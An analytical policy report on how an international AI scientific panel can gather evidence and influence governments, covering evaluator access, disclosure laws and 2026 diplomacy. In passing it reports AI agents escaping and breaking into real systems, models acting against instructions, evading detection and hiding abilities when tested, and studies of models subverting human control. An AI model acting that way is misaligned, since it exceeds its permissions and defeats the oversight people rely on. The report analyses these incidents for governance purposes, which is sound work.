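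The UN Panel avoided this risk in its brief on AI agents by not estimating how likely a severe loss of control is or how soon it might happen. The Panel may have had no good basis for an estimate, and its 40 members would have struggled to agree on one. But governments have to decide how much to spend on preventing a loss of control, and those that get no estimate from scientists will use their own, which may be much worse.

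### What speed costs in review and participation

The IPCC is slow partly because its authors have so much to read. The assessment that Ho and colleagues used for comparison covered 14,000 papers, or about 60 per author. If the UN Panel's 40 members tried to cover as many, they would have 350 each, and they are supposed to report every year. The AI literature relevant to risk is smaller, but it grows quickly. As Pouget and colleagues point out, much of the important work appears without peer review, so the members have to check its quality themselves.

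AI could take over some of this reading. The UN Panel reported that AI assistance can reduce the work of screening papers for relevance by roughly 60% in some settings. The members would still have to read the relevant papers, argue about what they mean and agree on a text. If screening takes up a fifth of the writers' time, a 60% reduction would save 12% overall, so a three-month project would finish about 11 days early.

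Using AI for screening would also introduce new errors. Language models sometimes invent references, which a careful assistant can catch by looking up each paper, but omissions are harder to notice. Models work less well in languages with little training data, so they may overlook studies from the countries that the UN Panel was partly meant to include. It is also awkward to use an AI company's product to select the evidence on whether that company's products are dangerous. A panel could reduce the problem by using models from several developers and having people check a random sample of the rejected papers, though this would save less time.

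Review takes longer than reading, and most of its value comes early. Suppose a draft contains 16 serious mistakes and each month of review finds half of those that remain. After three months, two mistakes are left, and time horizons have grown by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7. Three more months would probably remove both, but by then time horizons would have grown by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8. For a table of test scores, the extra three months would do more harm than good.

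Longer review is more worthwhile for findings that age slowly. An explanation of why training can lead AI agents to hide what they do will probably be as useful in six months as it is now, and a mistake in it could mislead governments for years. According to Oweke, the advantage of the long cycles at the IPCC and IPBES is that they allow extensive review of drafts and produce reports that stand up to scientific scrutiny. A panel that reviews everything for the same length of time will be too slow with its scores, too hasty with its explanations, or both.

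It would make more sense to separate test results from findings that last. Staff could keep a public table of the results, with a date and success rate for each, and update it every month after a light check. The members could then spend their time on the lasting findings. Pouget and colleagues wanted a fast report and a slow one for similar reasons, but they divided the work between two institutions by subject and participants. A single body could instead divide it by how quickly the findings age, which would need less diplomacy.

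Participation is harder to speed up than review. The IPCC has to wait for 195 governments to approve its summaries. The interim International AI Safety Report, in 2024, was much faster, but members of its advisory panel still had a chance to object. According to Pouget and colleagues, the Irish representative recorded a concern that the tone was too negative. If the chair had given the panel only a few days to comment, some members would probably not have had time to form a view.

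Short deadlines are hardest on the governments with the fewest experts. The UK can ask its AI Security Institute to comment on a draft within a week, but most countries have no such institute. The UN Panel cites an estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Even in advanced economies, most governments lack the technical staff to keep up with AI. A very fast process could therefore be formally open to every country while only a dozen or so influenced the text.

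An assessment body could partly make up for this by consulting governments before it starts writing. Officials from countries without AI experts may not be able to check a test score in a week, but they can say months in advance which harms worry them and which decisions they have to make. The writers could then produce quick updates on those questions without consulting governments again each time. Governments would have less control over the wording than they have at the IPCC, and some would object, especially when an update was unfavorable to them.

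## Whether a body without legal powers can see the evidence

Climate scientists can check one another's work because much of their evidence is public. Anyone can download temperature records, satellite measurements and the output of the main climate models. The physicist Richard Muller, who doubted the standard estimates of global warming, helped set up the Berkeley Earth project in 2010 to recalculate the temperature record. Two years later he announced that the standard estimates had been right. Some oil companies kept their climate research private, but other scientists could reach the same results by measuring the same atmosphere.

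An outsider who doubts a developer's account of a frontier model cannot fully check it without the developer's cooperation. The developer holds the model, the training data, most of the test results and the logs of what the model did inside the company. Few organisations could afford to train a second copy, and those that could would not know how, because developers keep their methods secret.

### Evidence that developers choose to share

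Government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI described this as part of a wider gap between what AI companies know and what the rest of society knows. Companies also largely design the safety tests for their own models and set their own risk thresholds.

Who chooses which data to share can matter more than how much is shared. Suppose a developer runs 20 safety tests and four give worrying results. It could share only the other 16, and a government would see a thorough set of tests with nothing wrong. The developer may not be acting dishonestly, because its staff may sincerely believe the four tests were faulty. An assessor who could pick five of the 20 tests at random would have a 72% chance of finding at least one of the four.

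Complete test results would help, but they are less informative than they used to be, because models score almost perfectly on many standard tests and may hide a dangerous ability when they recognise that someone is testing them.

Both problems make assessors depend more on evidence that only the company can see. When a model passes every test, people have to judge it by its performance in real work, and only the developer's staff have seen an unreleased model do that work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes a case from February 2026, in which Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff because its models had saturated most of its tests of autonomy. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, assessors also need records of how it behaves at other times.

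### Kinds of access and what each can support

The table lists the main kinds of access, from the shallowest to the deepest.

| Access | Claims it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | What the developer says it tested and found | Whether the account is complete |
| The released model | What ordinary users can get it to do | What it can do without safeguards |
| Testing before release | Which dangerous abilities and weak safeguards it has | How it behaves in real use |
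| Model internals | Whether there are signs of deception or hidden knowledge | How the company uses the model |
| Staff and internal records | What models did in real use, and whether the company follows its own safety rules | What staff never noticed or recorded |

An international body can already collect published documents. For example, companies report on their own safety practices through a framework that the OECD hosts. In its submission in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI wrote that it passes on outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to decide what is relevant.

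With the released model, an assessor can prove that a safeguard fails by breaking it once, but proving that a safeguard works is much harder. If a model has a 0.3% chance of misbehaving each time it runs, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 1,000 runs is 0.997^1000, or about 5%. So an assessor who sees 1,000 clean runs cannot confidently rule out a failure rate of 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million uses. The developer's logs might contain those failures. The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test.

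Assessors can examine the internals of open-weight models without asking permission, because the developers let anyone download the trained model. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight. But downloading a model does not reveal how the company trained it, what its staff worried about, or what else it has built. Methods for reading a model's internals are also immature. The Panel saw promise in studying the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but only if that reasoning is faithful to what the model is doing and people can understand it.

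Interviews with staff can point assessors to problems they would not have thought to look for. They also help with questions about the company's conduct, which assessors cannot answer by testing a model. If a company promises to pause training after a serious warning, an assessor needs to know whether anyone raised one and what happened next.

### What voluntary access had produced by late 2026

Government institutes in the United States and the UK have tested models by agreement with developers for several years. In 2024, they ran their first joint test of a model before its release, on an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the testers got the model to give answers that its safeguards should have prevented. Two governments can evidently test models together without a treaty, at least when they are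 close allies.

These tests have found problems that developers missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two security flaws that the US institute found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the user's behalf. The testers first thought that attackers could not exploit the flaws, but when they combined the flaws with a method for hijacking AI agents, the attack succeeded about half the time.

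The UK AI Security Institute has also tested models with their safeguards off, which shows what they can do, including things their developers block for customers. On 1 December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access, so a real company might be harder to attack. The institute thought the result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk. Any international panel can cite a published result like this.

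METR has had the deepest access of any outside evaluator. In October 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access*, Anthropic gave six METR staff office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Anthropic's other evaluators get less favorable terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological and chemical risks, needs the company's approval to publish.

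A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest team, six people who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert human control. METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run. Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will study the internals of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

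Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access", and critics think these terms fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

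OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This right is useful because readers will know that information is missing, though not whether it is trivial or alarming.

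Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own reviewers. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has some reason to be lenient, and an evaluator that depends on the company's money has a stronger one. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years.

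So far METR does not appear to have been especially lenient. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. It is harder to know what an evaluator would do, or how much a company would let it publish, if the evaluator concluded that the risk was high.

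### Whether an international panel can use other people's findings

The UN Panel can use anything evaluators publish. Its first thematic brief, for example, drew on an outside investigation of the July incident at OpenAI. But a panel that relies on other people's work takes on its weaknesses. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three investigators had a total of six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of them later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

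Redactions are a bigger obstacle. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for the speed-up as 1.3 to 3 times, so the researchers were quite unsure even after seeing the private data.

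Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing exactly what was speeding up the research could give other developers a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a serious argument for anyone worried about the speed of AI development. However, a company that only wanted to protect its trade secrets would make the same argument, and an outsider cannot tell how much of the material was redacted for each reason.

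The subject of an assessment seems to affect how much a company redacts. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A panel can therefore expect better evidence about how models misbehave than about how companies build them.

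When the evidence is secret, the Panel can report only that METR examined it and what METR concluded. That conclusion still deserves some weight because METR is a specialist, but the Panel may not be able to get a second opinion. METR was the only evaluator in Anthropic's top tier of access when the company announced the scheme. METR also works at OpenAI, so the Panel should not treat METR's reports on the two companies as fully independent of each other.

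The Panel's members could ask to read the redacted passages in confidence, but the request would probably fail. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds its model architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the six evaluators have found. A company this cautious would be very unlikely to share its files with 40 people from 37 countries, some with ties to rival governments.

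Sending evaluators a few standard questions might be more realistic. The Panel could ask, for instance, whether they saw a model conceal its actions, and whether any unreleased model was much more capable than the best public one. Companies could agree beforehand not to redact the answers. The Panel would then get comparable answers from several companies without seeing anyone's trade secrets, though any company could still refuse.

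### What the law can compel

Regulators can now get some evidence without developers' consent. The EU AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to test them, assess the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents and, if those are not enough, access to the model, including its source code.

The Act also shows how an advisory body can use another body's legal powers. The EU's scientific panel on general-purpose AI cannot compel a company to do anything, but it can ask the Commission to demand information that the panel needs for its work. The UN Panel could see much more if a government with authority over developers agreed to demand information on its behalf. The EU would find this difficult at present, because the Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that promise to protect it, and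 a UN panel is not a regulator.

California requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, but it exempts the incident reports from its public records law. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary with the details anonymised and combined. The UN Panel will be able to tell from that summary whether incidents are becoming more common, but it will learn little about why any of them happened.

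Neither law guarantees that companies will report comparable information. Jackson and colleagues point out that both leave the methods of risk assessment largely undefined. The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and researchers disagree about what they are. If one company reports a low risk and another a moderate one, the difference may come from their methods rather than their models.

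CBS News reported in October 2026 that the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI and was reportedly seeking documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the commission had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. A subpoena can force a company to hand over documents it would never volunteer. But the commission wants to know whether companies deceived consumers or treated them unfairly, which is a narrower question than how dangerous their models are. US law also generally keeps subpoenaed documents confidential, so other assessors may see little until the commission brings a case.

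Courts make more of their evidence public, but somewhat haphazardly. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 and, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The Panel would have to treat this as one side's accusation until a court had examined the evidence. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's nonprofit mission, noted that an earlier trial involving Altman revealed that OpenAI's safety committee had twice formally requested a delay to models. This basic fact about how the company manages risk came out only because of a lawsuit about something else, and the testimony left out most of the details of when and why the committee made the requests.

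The federal process for vetting new models will probably add little to the public record. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House planned to show its framework only to the companies that choose to take part. Semafor suggested that the reason for secrecy is that early knowledge of a model's hacking abilities could help the US government with both attack and defence. A government with that motive might learn a great deal and still tell the UN nothing. *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (CSO Online, 2026) describes OpenAI's proposal to make federal evaluations mandatory for the most capable models, without letting regulators block a release. This would give the US government more evidence, but other countries would benefit only if it published or shared the results.

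Domestic law can therefore give an international panel access to published safety frameworks, incident counts and evidence made public in court. This may be enough for the Panel's broad findings on how AI systems fail, especially alongside the work of METR and the government institutes. Most of the detailed evidence will stay with the national authority that collected it. Governments could change this without a full treaty if their regulators agreed on a common incident report and sent the Panel a version without trade secrets. This would work only for countries that have disclosure rules and are willing to share.

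### Models that companies have not released

Companies can use a new model internally for months before they release it, if they release it at all. These models are the hardest for outsiders to assess and may matter most, because the most capable model in the world at any given time is probably one of them. Most of the EU's duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market. California requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it keeps those summaries confidential too. Transluce will get access to some of OpenAI's unreleased models but, according to thezvi, cannot publish results about models that stay inside the company.

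Anthropic's data give some idea of what the public misses. The company's document on Haiku 5.5, one of its released models, had put the speed-up in the company's progress at 1.7 times. METR got 1.9 times on Anthropic's index of test scores, and Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The difference is small compared with METR's uncertainty, which ran from 1.5 to 2.8 times. But thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models make it much harder to attribute the apparent acceleration to a single unusual model, which was still possible with public models alone.

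The information also arrives late. On 5 November, METR published its view that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold, nearly four months after the July date it had assessed. A panel that waited for METR's report before writing its own would have published even later, when Anthropic's staff would have been using newer models.

A body without legal powers can get access to companies' internal models if the companies agree. For the exercise in February and March 2026, all four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the reasoning the models wrote out as they worked. No Chinese developer took part, and the four companies can refuse next time.

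## Whether governments act on the findings

Even an assessment body with excellent access to evidence could change nothing if governments ignored its reports. The UN Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. By December it was too early to expect a treaty, but five months is long enough to see who uses the findings, and for what. The timing of a decision is weak evidence that a report influenced it, because so much happened in AI politics in 2026 that almost any decision came soon after some report. A citation is better evidence, although politicians also cite reports to support what they already wanted to do.

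### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The Panel's co-chairs presented the report on 6 July, at the opening of the two-day Global Dialogue on AI Governance. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended, with over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. António Guterres later said that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in such discussions, according to UA.News' *UN Secretary-General Guterres calls for discussing global AI safety rules*.

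In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, Guterres drew three warnings from the science, about the speed of AI, the concentration of power, and the difficulty of telling truth from fakes. He then called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. This roughly matches the process Maria Ressa had described, in which the Panel supplies evidence and politicians prescribe what to do. But Guterres does not govern a country, and the delegations representing national governments were less specific.

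*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Union's representative stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline. The United States sent a White House adviser, who talked about adoption and economic growth. In the six months of consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The Panel's report came out too late to influence that ranking.

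The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas of emerging agreement that the Dialogue's co-chairs found. First, countries should weigh AI's opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access. Second, gaps in computing power, data and skills need sustained investment. Third, human rights, and children's safety in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system. Fourth, no government or company can govern AI alone, so the UN is a useful place to meet. None of the four includes a binding obligation or a commitment to test frontier models. The co-chairs probably could not have written anything much more specific, because they had to satisfy 163 delegations.

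At a private discussion on 23 July, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, several experts nevertheless thought the Panel's report had helped the UN to talk about safety and security as well as capacity-building. Others found the Dialogue too abstract. They also found it awkward that the Panel has a three-year term while the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more.

### The September call for mandatory testing

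On 21 September, on the sidelines of the General Assembly, the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister launched a more demanding text. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. The list includes Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but not France, the United Kingdom, the United States or China.

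The signatories want companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

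This goes well beyond anything agreed in Geneva, but it is still only a request. The signatories demand mandatory testing from companies but do not promise to pass laws requiring it. A government could also "explore" an institution for years without breaking its word.

The text does not mention the UN Panel, and nothing in it shows that the Panel's work influenced it. Its stated reasons are that AI systems had recently circumvented safeguards in tests and broken into real systems, and that leading scientists and executives were worried about the pace of development. The drafters may well have read the Panel's July report, and Yoshua Bengio could easily be one of the scientists they had in mind.

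The Panel published its first thematic brief, on the escape of OpenAI's agents, on the same day. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Guterres welcomed the call and the brief in a single statement and encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the Panel. The brief is unlikely to have led to the call unless the 22 leaders saw it in advance, since they must have settled their wording before it came out.

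The Panel had a more direct audience two days later, when its co-chair, Bengio, briefed the UN Security Council. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), this was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Bengio said that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection, Xinhua reported. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for common standards for measuring what models can do. The briefing evidently did not bring governments to the same conclusion. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that France wanted an international framework to regulate AI, China wanted stronger regulatory frameworks and emergency response mechanisms, and the United States opposed a global regulator.

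Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reports that 128 of 194 delegations raised AI in their speeches, up from five delegations four years earlier. One leader who named the Panel, Brazil's president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained that a handful of technology companies were bypassing it, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

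### The appeal in Barbados and the next dates

At the same General Assembly session, Guterres had proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He repeated the proposal on 23 November at a summit that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* quotes him asking member states to "begin discussions", while The Brussels Times reports that he wanted the framework in place by the following year.

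The framework Guterres urged would cover coordinated testing, minimum transparency requirements and independent evaluation of frontier models. In his opening speech, summarised in WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), he said he did not assume that one model would suit every country. He wanted national approaches to work together through comparable assessments and common terms. The framework need not be a treaty. States could do much of this coordination with guidelines, which would be quicker to agree but easier to ignore.

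Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes the hosts' closing declaration as a political appeal without firm financial commitments, and finds no evidence that the US or Chinese government promised anything. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push governments to act.

The Panel's second brief, on capacity-building, did come up in Barbados. Panel member Vukosi Marivate explained that models perform worse, and may be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. This fits Guterres's proposal for a fund, with initial pledges of about $3 billion, that would among other things help countries test AI in local conditions. But he announced in July, four months before the brief, that he would soon submit recommendations for the fund. The brief therefore cannot have given him the idea,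 though it may help him persuade donors.

The General Assembly will hold an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December 2026. According to Biometric Update, the meeting is meant to build political support for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, where the Panel will present its first comprehensive report. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had also signed a declaration asking the General Assembly to open negotiations on Singapore's proposed framework convention. A resolution opening those negotiations would be a much clearer sign of progress than another appeal.

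### National laws that use the assessments

The better evidence that assessment can influence binding rules comes from domestic law. Participants in the July discussion said that Chinese AI law contains the categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk from the international safety reports, and that these categories were shaping how people in China track risks. Tanner and colleagues report that California's incident-reporting provisions draw on both the International AI Safety Report and a study the state commissioned.

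The claim about China comes from anonymous experts, so it deserves some caution. The influence is also modest, because a government can borrow a report's categories without accepting its assessment of how serious the risks are. Still, two regulators as politically different as China and California both seem to have found the same report useful.

It makes sense that national lawmakers would use an assessment sooner than diplomats, because someone drafting a law needs definitions and can take them from a report without needing 192 other governments to agree. If enough countries borrow from the same report, their laws may cover similar incidents in similar terms, which would leave treaty negotiators with fewer differences to resolve. The International AI Safety Report has also had more time to influence legislation than the UN Panel, whose first report is too recent for many laws to have drawn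 on it.

### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power, and they have been more willing to talk to each other than to accept a common institution. In his speech to the General Assembly on 22 September, President Trump ruled out any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, Global Times reported. Later that week he hosted Xi Jinping in Washington, and the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for communicating about incidents.

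ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of a dialogue for exchanging views on risks and benefits. The announcements agree closely, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, and the Chinese government calls it AI. Neither announcement, as quoted, mentions the UN Panel, the International AI Safety Report or any plan for a joint assessment.

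They also did not settle what the channel is for. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through it, or what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its major AI companies report serious incidents to it. The two sides would also need a common threshold for alerting each other, and probably technical staff to apply it.

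Suppose the United States notified China whenever an AI agent broke into a foreign computer, while China gave notice only if the break-in caused physical damage. The Americans would send many alerts and receive hardly any. They might conclude that China was hiding incidents, even though both countries were following their own rules.

Figures for even a well-documented incident can be confusing. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents penetrated Hugging Face. According to UN News's summary of the UN Panel's brief, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. These figures probably measure different things, since an agent could send messages without attacking Hugging Face. Two rival governments in a crisis would need to work that out quickly. A common definition of an incident, which Bengio requested at the Security Council, would help, and the United States could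 adopt one without accepting any UN authority over AI.

Before the next round of talks, in Shenzhen in November, experts told VOA that the two sides could usefully exchange information about recent incidents and their own assessments of the risks. That would be a start, but each government would be describing its own view, without shared evidence to support it.

The Shenzhen talks produced few public results. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said the leaders had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details, and that China's account called for AI to remain under human control. Voice of America reported in November that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included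 that agreement. If the two governments exchanged assessments in private, neither has announced it.

Both countries are also building groups of their own. By the end of July, 29 countries had signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and wants to base in Shanghai. The US-led Pax Silica initiative, which concerns supply chains for chips and AI, had 24 signatories. Participants in the July discussion doubted that the Chinese organisation involved any clear commitments, and several also questioned what Pax Silica had to offer. They worried that the two groups would push other countries to choose sides. A shared assessment might help countries that want to belong to both, but either sponsor seems unlikely to let the UN Panel set its agenda.

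### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Even if governments accept an assessment, they may take a long time to turn it into rules. The UN talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, are a discouraging example.

On the podcast *Global Dispatches*, Renata Dwan, a senior fellow at the UN Foundation, traced the talks on autonomous weapons to a warning in 2013. Christof Heyns, an independent expert reporting to the UN Human Rights Council, said then that such weapons could violate the laws of war. By 2014 governments were discussing them under an existing treaty on inhumane weapons. An expert with no power to make rules had therefore got the subject onto the diplomatic agenda within about a year.

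Governments then took until 21 November 2026 to agree to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. People disagree about whether the outcome is progress. Goldberg called it a setback for efforts to negotiate a binding treaty.

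The talks on autonomous weapons are a poor guide to how long talks on frontier AI would take, because armies want these weapons and the states developing them can block agreement in a forum that works by consensus. At the same pace, counting from the creation of the UN Panel in 2025, governments would agree to start drafting on frontier AI in 2038. Dwan considers military AI diplomacy distinct from the diplomacy of AI governance generally. Talks can also go quickly when the main producers want a deal, as with the Montreal Protocol, which took about nine months to negotiate.

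Drafting alone could still be too slow for some kinds of rule. The weapons experts have two years for their text. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will grow 11 to 64 times over in that period. A limit based on what models could do at the start of the talks would then be badly out of date by the end.

Dwan also sees signs that opinion on AI safety is changing. She helped negotiate the Global Digital Compact, which governments adopted in 2024, and remembers considerable resistance to discussing safety at all. Some developing countries suspected that rich ones would use safety concerns to deny them technology, much as they felt the nuclear non-proliferation treaty had done. Two years later, she finds more agreement that governments should talk about safety and managing risk.

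### Did incidents matter more than reports?

Governments had reports to read in 2026, but they also watched AI agents break into real companies and public bodies. On 23 September, the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics portal. Comparing the main political steps of the year shows where reports and incidents came in:

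| Step in 2026 | Role of the UN Panel | Role of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogue, 6–7 July | The co-chairs presented the preliminary report | OpenAI had not yet disclosed the escape of its agents |
| Finnish and Norwegian call, 21 September | No mention in the text | One of the stated reasons |
| Security Council meeting, 23 September | Bengio gave a briefing | Part of the background, and of Bengio's briefing |
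| US–China dialogue and channel, 25 September | No mention in the announced terms | The purpose of the channel |
| Barbados appeal, 23 November | Members' findings on languages supported calls for local testing | Guterres cited recent outages and cyberattacks |

Incidents seem to explain the September decisions better than reports do. In early July, with a new scientific assessment available, governments agreed on little beyond investment, rights and cooperation. Eleven weeks later, after the escape became public, 20 of them asked for mandatory testing and an institution that could enable verification. Even the US government, which voted against the Panel and rejected global governance, agreed with its main rival on a channel for incidents.

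This comparison is imperfect because the July text had to reflect the views of 163 delegations, while Finland and Norway needed support only from leaders who liked their draft. Some governments were also interested in incidents before the summer. Tanner and colleagues list incident sharing among the subjects G7 leaders discussed in June.

People inside the industry also gave warnings. In early September a former Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, said that AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI then called for development to slow down. Boston 25 News' *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* reports that Guterres was responding to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive when he warned on 16 September against a race to the bottom on safety. These warnings did not persuade Trump, who that same week called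 the threat of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

A report can still influence what a government does when an incident determines when it acts. For example, after a fire, a city council may install sprinklers because a study it had ignored recommended them. To find out whether something similar happened with AI, a historian would have to ask the people who drafted the September call what they had been reading, as Agrawala did with the founders of the IPCC.

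The UN Panel is at a disadvantage here because it is not allowed to recommend remedies. Governments that wanted proposals in September had to take them from elsewhere, and ideas such as capability thresholds and independent testing had been circulating for years. The Panel could explain what had gone wrong and how worried to be. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* describes Panel members doing this on the day the brief came out. Bengio separated what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, and said that shouting does not help much when other people can shout too.

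This sort of explanation is valuable because incidents are a biased guide to risk. The break-ins of 2026 were dramatic, but all the ones Biometric Update lists happened during testing, and an Australian government review found that the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data. A government that based its priorities on the news would concentrate on escaped agents. It would neglect harms that build up slowly, such as weaker safeguards in languages with little training data, and would do nothing about an engineered pandemic until one had started.

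Public alarm also tends to fade. Patrick Szell thought governments agreed on ozone rules while people were still worried. Governments that want to do the same for AI will need definitions and testing methods ready before the next serious incident. When the United States and China agreed in September to warn each other about incidents, they had not yet settled what counted as one.
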